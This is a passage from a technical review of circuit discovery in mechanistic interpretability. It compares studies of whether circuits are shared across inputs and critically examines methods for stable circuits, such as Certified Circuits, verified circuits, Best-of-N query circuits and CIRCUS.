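| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues also found that the circuit's activations from one pattern could control the verb in another. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than transfer alone, because the model has to use the copied signal in the same way. However, simple sentences were a weak source of activations for the other patterns, and the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb. The circuit also leaves out a weaker route through another head, so the patterns could share the main route and differ elsewhere.

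The next table separates what each study varied from how it tested sameness.

| Study | What varied | Test of sameness | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou | Word frequency | Overlap, transfer and interchange | Different edges, but similar performance |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence pattern | Mainly overlap | Two separate groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small |
| Franco and colleagues | Wording and name order | Overlap, including the direction of signals | Groups of IOI circuits that differ between models |
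| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | Variants of a task, such as active and passive sentences | Transfer | Transfer both ways in fewer than half of the pairs |
| Yao and colleagues | Sentence pattern | Transfer, with some interchange | One circuit works on several agreement patterns |

No study in the table applied all three tests to sentence patterns in the same model, so the apparent disagreement could come from the inputs, the models or the tests.

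### An experiment for a disputed case

For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a researcher could take one pattern from each of Wu and colleagues' two groups and extract several circuits for each, to measure how much circuits differ within the same pattern. The researcher would then test each pattern's circuits on the other pattern, keeping only the chosen edges. They would also copy the singular or plural signal from one pattern into the other in the middle layers, before the model selects a verb. If a plural signal from either pattern produces a plural verb in the other, the model uses that signal in the same way in both, even if the circuits share few edges.

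The opposite signals at head 9.9 in the IOI task need a similar test, because GPT-2 small could produce them with a single mechanism or with a separate one for each name order. A single mechanism that controls which position the head selects would also send different signals for "first" and "second", just as an agreement mechanism sends different signals for singular and plural.

Two prompts with the same answer in different positions could distinguish these possibilities. In "Then, Kelly and Jack went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly", the first name. Changing "Kelly and Jack" to "Jack and Kelly" keeps the answer but makes it the second name. The researcher would copy the signals that the Name Movers receive at the last token from the first prompt into the second. They would do this for all the Name Movers at once and hold the backup heads fixed, so that other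 heads cannot hide the effect.

If the model now answers "Jack", the signals specify a position and the heads read them the same way for both name orders, which points to one mechanism. If it still answers "Kelly", the signals may identify the name itself. To confirm this, the researcher would copy signals from a prompt in which Kelly gives the basketball. The answer should then change to "Jack". If the copied signals only make the two names about equally likely, although signals from another prompt with the same name order work normally, the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two name orders at this stage.

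## Methods that aim for circuits stable across inputs

Larger datasets and more accurate scores, such as CEAP's, tend to make circuits more stable, but they do not guarantee that any particular edge will be stable. Some newer methods are designed specifically for stability, though they differ in what they are meant to keep stable.

*Certified Circuits* aims for a circuit that stays the same when the discovery set changes slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) aims for a circuit that still agrees with the model when an input changes slightly. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for a small circuit that explains the answer to one prompt. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) looks for the part of one prompt's circuit that remains under different pruning settings.

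| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Circuits* | With 99.9% confidence, a certified component keeps its majority vote after up to r changes to the dataset | Independent random deletions | 1,000 extractions, or about 2.4 times the cost of one if the program can store scores for each example |
| Hadad and colleagues | The circuit's output stays close to the model's for every input in a neighbourhood | A network small enough for a verifier | 3 to 50 minutes per circuit instead of less than a second |
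| Wu and Barez | None | Paraphrases give useful alternative circuits | About 132 seconds per circuit instead of 9.5 |
| Parekh | None | A reasonable choice of pruning settings | 5.5% more than a single run |

### Voting across repeated extractions

Consensus voting comes from stability selection, a statistical technique that Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced for choosing variables. As *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes it, a researcher repeats the selection on many resampled datasets and keeps the variables that are selected often enough. For circuits, the inclusion frequency of an edge is the fraction of extracted circuits that contain it.

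Suppose a researcher resamples a dataset ten times and extracts a three-edge circuit each time. Under the default threshold of 0.7 in *RobustModelMaker*, the consensus keeps edges that appear in at least seven of the ten circuits.

| Edge | Circuits that contain it | Inclusion frequency | In the consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | No |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | No |
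| E | 2 | 0.2 | No |

The consensus is A and B. But suppose that C and D can substitute for each other, so that every circuit contains exactly one of them. The consensus then contains neither, although all ten circuits had one or the other. A low frequency therefore does not show that an edge is unimportant, and *RobustModelMaker* makes the same point about variables. A later version of stability selection, by Shah and Samworth, limits the expected number of wrongly included variables but does not guard against leaving out variables that matter.

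A simpler relative of voting keeps edges whose scores have a consistent sign. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) scores every edge on a number of bootstrap datasets, then calculates the interval

mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the scores) / √(number of bootstrap datasets)

It keeps an edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side. Dividing by the square root of the number of resamples makes this test too lenient. The standard deviation across bootstrap datasets already estimates how much the average score would vary between samples, so dividing it makes the interval shrink as the researcher runs more resamples, even though the data stay the same. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval includes zero after 25 resamples (−0.096 to 0.296) but not after 100 (0.002 to 0.198).

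### A certificate against changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* adds a mathematical guarantee to the vote. The method works with any procedure that turns a dataset into a circuit of neurons or edges:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Extract a circuit from the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
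4. Certify a component as in the circuit if its true inclusion frequency is above a threshold τ, and as out if its exclusion frequency is above τ. A statistical test, corrected for the number of components, decides whether the votes are enough to conclude this.
5. Abstain on all other components, and leave them out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose that two versions of the dataset differ by r insertions, deletions or substitutions. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove every example involved in those changes, and the remaining data are then the same for both versions. A component's inclusion frequency can therefore differ between the versions by at most 1 − p^r. A component that starts above τ keeps a majority if τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5, so the largest number of changes the method can tolerate is

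r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For images, the team used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One change can lower a frequency by at most 0.4, which leaves it above 0.55. Two changes can lower it by 0.64, so the certificate covers only one change.

The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that a certified component stays certified after these changes, but the proof shows only that it keeps its majority. A component with a frequency of 0.96 could fall to 0.56 after one change, and the method would then abstain and drop it from the circuit. A component on which the method first abstained could also become certified. The circuit can therefore change within the certified radius, although no component can go from being certified as inside the circuit to being certified as outside it.

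The certificate also covers much smaller changes to the dataset than drawing a fresh sample. The image circuits came from 50 pictures per class, and a fresh sample could replace all 50. The overlap of 0.973 is between repeated runs that made new random deletions from the same set of pictures. A procedure that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would receive a perfect certificate, so stability has to come with evidence that the circuit is faithful.

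For GPT-2 small, the team reports certificates for up to 59 changes in a dataset of 100 prompts. These require p = 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt per extraction. The vote then mostly measures how often an edge appears in circuits for one or two prompts, much like the reuse that Li and Subramani measured. About 37% of the draws would contain no prompts. If the program redraws the empty ones, the deletions are no longer independent and the formula for r does not apply as it stands. If it keeps them, whatever circuit it returns for an empty dataset gets about 37% of the votes.

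### What the certified circuits gain

The table compares certified circuits with ordinary circuits found with the same scoring method, each at the size where it was most accurate. Circuit size is the share of the model's neurons for images and of its edges for text. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify. The harder IOI prompts contain distracting clauses.

| Model and test data | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit: accuracy, size | Certified circuit: accuracy, size |
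|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83, 70% | 0.95, 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60, 40% | 0.94, 34% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.00 | 1.00, 30% | 1.00, 13% |
| GPT-2 small, harder IOI with distractors | 0.79 | 0.85, 30% | 0.91, 30% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 1.00 | 1.00, 4% | 1.00, 1% |

The image results are weaker evidence than they look because the team tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that reaches 94% where the full model reaches 7% is not reproducing the model's behaviour, and may just favour its own class. In another image model, ViT-B/16, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points in peak accuracy.

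The smaller language circuits are more interesting because accuracy stayed at 100% on the standard tasks. But the team tried nine combinations of p and τ for each task and reported the most accurate circuit, breaking ties by choosing the smallest. Some of the reduction in size could come from this selection.

In ResNet-101, the certified circuits were also more accurate than circuits from a majority vote over the same 1,000 extractions, so the strict threshold has an effect beyond averaging. The paper's pictures of what individual neurons respond to suggest why. Neurons certified as part of the digital watch circuit responded to watch faces and dials, while many on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists.

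The certificate takes little compute when each example's score does not depend on the others, because the program can score every image once and reuse the scores. This reduced the time for 1,000 extractions from 1,007 seconds to 2.4. A search such as ACDC, where each test depends on the edges already removed, would probably need all 1,000 runs. Having too few images can also limit certification. With 50 images per class, certificates for 11 or more changes made the circuits noticeably less accurate. With 1,000 images, circuits certified for 59 changes outperformed the ordinary ones on every image benchmark.

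### Agreement over a neighbourhood of inputs

Hadad and colleagues ask for a different kind of stability. Their circuit must stay close to the full network on every input near a set of sample images:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z with ‖z − x_j‖ ≤ ε

Here f_G(z) is the network's output on input z, and f_C(z) is the circuit's output with everything outside it held constant. Each x_j is a sample image, ε limits how far z may be from x_j, and δ is the largest permitted difference in output.

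No finite number of tests can establish this, because a neighbourhood contains infinitely many images. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Verifiers normally examine one network, so the team joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. The search starts with the full network and goes through its components, removing each one only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the condition.

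They compared this with the same search using only sampled inputs, and extracted 100 circuits with each method on each dataset. The table shows how many of the circuits from sampled inputs agreed with the network over the whole neighbourhood, as all the verified circuits do by construction.

| Dataset | Circuits from sampled inputs that pass | Mean size: sampled, verified | Mean time: sampled, verified |
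|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23 s, 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31 s, 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11 s, 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01 s, 180 s |

A circuit can thus match the network on the images a researcher tests and fail on almost identical ones, and adding a few components is enough to prevent this. The same approach can also be applied to the values that replace activations outside the circuit. When Hadad and colleagues let these activations take any values they could have across a neighbourhood of inputs, only 33 to 63% of the circuits found by replacing them with zeros or averages still agreed with the network.

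This guarantee is independent of the one in *Certified Circuits*. Hadad and colleagues verify how a circuit behaves near particular images, but a different batch of images could still produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* limits how the votes can change with the dataset, but a certified circuit could still disagree with the model after a tiny change to one image. Neither guarantee extends to a new photograph of the same object, because its pixels differ too much from those of the first photograph.

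Even a circuit that agrees with the network on every input may not be unique. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, the network's output always equals its second input. One component passes on that input directly, and two others can together compute it from both inputs. These form two circuits that share no components, and each agrees with the network on all possible inputs.

Language models pose further problems for this approach. Current verifiers cannot handle large models, and a small change to a word's vector usually doesn't produce the vector of another word. A certificate covering such changes would therefore be little evidence that a circuit is stable across paraphrases.

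### Choosing the best circuit for one prompt

Wu and Barez try to explain a single answer instead of finding a circuit for the whole task. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits extracted from single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's behaviour on average, while a circuit of the same size built from averaged scores recovered about 65% over the dataset. They attribute the difference to noisy gradients and to interactions between edges, which are missed when each edge is scored separately.

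They also noticed that when a prompt's own circuit failed, a circuit from another wording sometimes worked on the original prompt. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, makes use of this:

1. Collect up to nine paraphrases of the prompt.
2. Score all edges separately on the prompt and on each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the same size from each set of scores.
4. Test all the circuits on the original prompt and keep the most faithful one.

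Faithfulness here is 1 − min(U, 1), where U is the unfaithfulness defined earlier. It therefore runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a circuit equally for exceeding the model's score and for falling short of it. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's edges) scored about 0.6 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuits found using the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

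Some of this improvement must come from selection, because Wu and Barez choose the best circuit using the same score they report. If each circuit had an independent 20% chance of matching the model on one prompt, at least one of ten would match 89% of the time. A circuit can also match a single number by accident fairly easily, as the erratic scores of small circuits on single prompts showed. Averaging the scores over the prompt and its paraphrases did no better than using the prompt alone, although it should have helped if the paraphrases mainly removed noise from a common mechanism.

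Luck does not fully explain the gain. On the astronomy questions in MMLU, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. However, adding random noise to the original scores, or randomly replacing some of a circuit's edges, also produced small faithful circuits. Paraphrases worked better than either method, but part of the gain seems to come from generating varied circuits and selecting among them.

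Wu and Barez argue that the circuits are variants of one mechanism. In one IOI example, seven circuits of 500 edges shared 66 edges, far more than chance would produce. But the shared edges cannot explain why some circuits work and others fail, because every circuit contains them. The "paraphrases" in this experiment were other IOI prompts with different words, not rewordings of the same sentence. Removing the chosen circuit from the model destroyed the behaviour, but so did removing the less faithful circuits that the other methods found.

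Their best evidence comes from prompts on which GPT-2 small favours a gender stereotype, such as "The doctor said that". For 32 prompts, they took the most and least faithful of ten circuits, looked for gender-related features in each, and set those features to zero. This reduced the logit bias by 0.81 for features from the most faithful circuits and by 0.23 for features from the least faithful. They had not selected the circuits for this effect, so the more faithful ones probably contain more of what the model uses.

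A more direct test would select a circuit using one corrupted prompt and score it using another. If the selected circuit then did no better than the other nine, its advantage was luck. Until someone runs such a test, Best-of-N shows only that a small circuit can reproduce a given answer, not that the model produced the answer that way. Best-of-N also does not make circuits robust to rewording, since a different circuit may score best on each paraphrase.

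### Stability across pruning settings

Parekh applies voting to a single prompt as well, but varies the pruning instead of the wording. Parekh starts with an attribution graph, whose nodes are learned features and whose edge weights measure the direct effect of one feature on another. Parekh prunes this graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds, then sorts the surviving edges by how often they were kept. Edges that survive every combination form the core, those that survive at least half are contingent, and the rest count as noise.

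The settings have to differ in more than overall strictness, because if each were stricter than the last, the core would just be the result of the strictest one. Parekh therefore pairs strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds in some settings and does the reverse in others.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived in at least one setting. Parekh also copied the activations of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for the same number of nodes of similar influence outside the core. Copying all surviving nodes shifted it by 34.2, so the core is important but incomplete.

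None of this shows how the core would change with the prompt, because all the pruned graphs come from the same prompt and use the same edge weights. If an edge has a weight of 5 on one prompt and 0 on its paraphrase, it survives every setting on the first and none on the second, so its inclusion frequency drops from 1 to 0. A frequency of 1 means that the edge's inclusion does not depend on the researcher's threshold, but it may still depend on the prompt. To measure stability across inputs, Parekh would have to repeat the procedure on many prompts and compare the cores.

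### When edges vary more than their use

Unstable edges may not matter in some applications. In *CircuitSteer*, two random draws of examples gave circuits with edge overlaps of only 0.58 to 0.77 but very similar steering vectors. Across the two draws, steering reduced toxic text by 0.175 ± 0.011 and sycophancy by 0.073 ± 0.003.

The method collects the features at either end of the chosen edges and averages their directions within each layer. Two circuits can therefore share many features even if their edges differ. For toxic text, the feature overlap was 0.86, so circuits of equal size share about 93% of their features. If the features pointed in unrelated directions, the two circuits' averages would have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, close to the measured 0.90.

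For sycophancy, the feature overlap was 0.62, and the same calculation predicts a similarity of 0.77, well below the measured 0.97. The features that differ between the two circuits must therefore point in similar directions, so it makes little difference which of them the search finds.

There are only two draws for each behaviour, and the circuit was less stable in another experiment in the same paper. With the sycophancy prompts fixed and newly drawn contrasting prompts of the same kind, the edge overlap fell to 0.20 and the cosine similarity to 0.45. The reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. Averaging can compensate for a moderate change in the circuit, but not one this large. The edges connect only features that are active together and point in similar directions, so these results are little evidence of how stable edges found by patching would be.

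### Mechanisms that a consensus leaves out

The main objection to consensus methods is that a circuit can be perfectly stable and still omit a mechanism the model uses on a minority of inputs. Suppose each extraction uses a single prompt, as is roughly true of the largest certificates in *Certified Circuits*, and τ is 0.90. An edge the model needs on 20% of prompts gets 20% of the votes, so the method abstains and leaves it out. An edge the model needs on 5% of prompts is absent from 95% of the extractions, so the method certifies that it is not in the circuit.

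Extracting circuits from more prompts of the same kind does not solve this. An edge that matters on only a few prompts has a small mean effect, and if that mean is below the cutoff, more data only makes the edge's exclusion more consistent.

Inclusion frequency cannot distinguish an accidental association from a real mechanism that the model needs only occasionally. The neurons that respond to wrists seem to support the view that components with inconsistent votes are mostly accidental, and that a circuit is better without them. But if the model does use wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without those neurons misrepresents the model, and a researcher looking for the model's weaknesses would want to know about them.

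The language circuits lost no accuracy on the standard tasks, but this is limited support for the method because accuracy compares a circuit's answers with the correct ones, not with the model's. On the harder IOI prompts with distractors, the certified circuit was right on 91% of prompts and the full model on 79%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 12% of these prompts, and the circuit lacks at least part of whatever leads the model to its wrong answers there.

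It is better to report the uncertain components than to discard them. Parekh reports them as a contingent group, which in one analysis contained about 6,200 edges with 45% of the total influence, compared with 625 edges in the core. Parekh also reports that the core retains 78% of the influence, so the two percentages must use different measures. In the voting example, a list of uncertain components would include edges C and D. If the researcher lists every abstention, it would also include the edge that the model needs on 20% of prompts, but it would still miss the edge that the model needs on 5%.

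Researchers can also cluster the prompts first and vote within each cluster. An edge used on 5% of all prompts could then be in the core for its own group, if the clustering finds that group. Clustering would not help with redundancy within a group, where extractions of the same mechanism can keep different edges. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the edges common to all of Bayat Makou's word-frequency conditions preserved only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. A strict consensus there would be stable but nearly useless, and a researcher would learn more by testing which discarded edges can replace one another.
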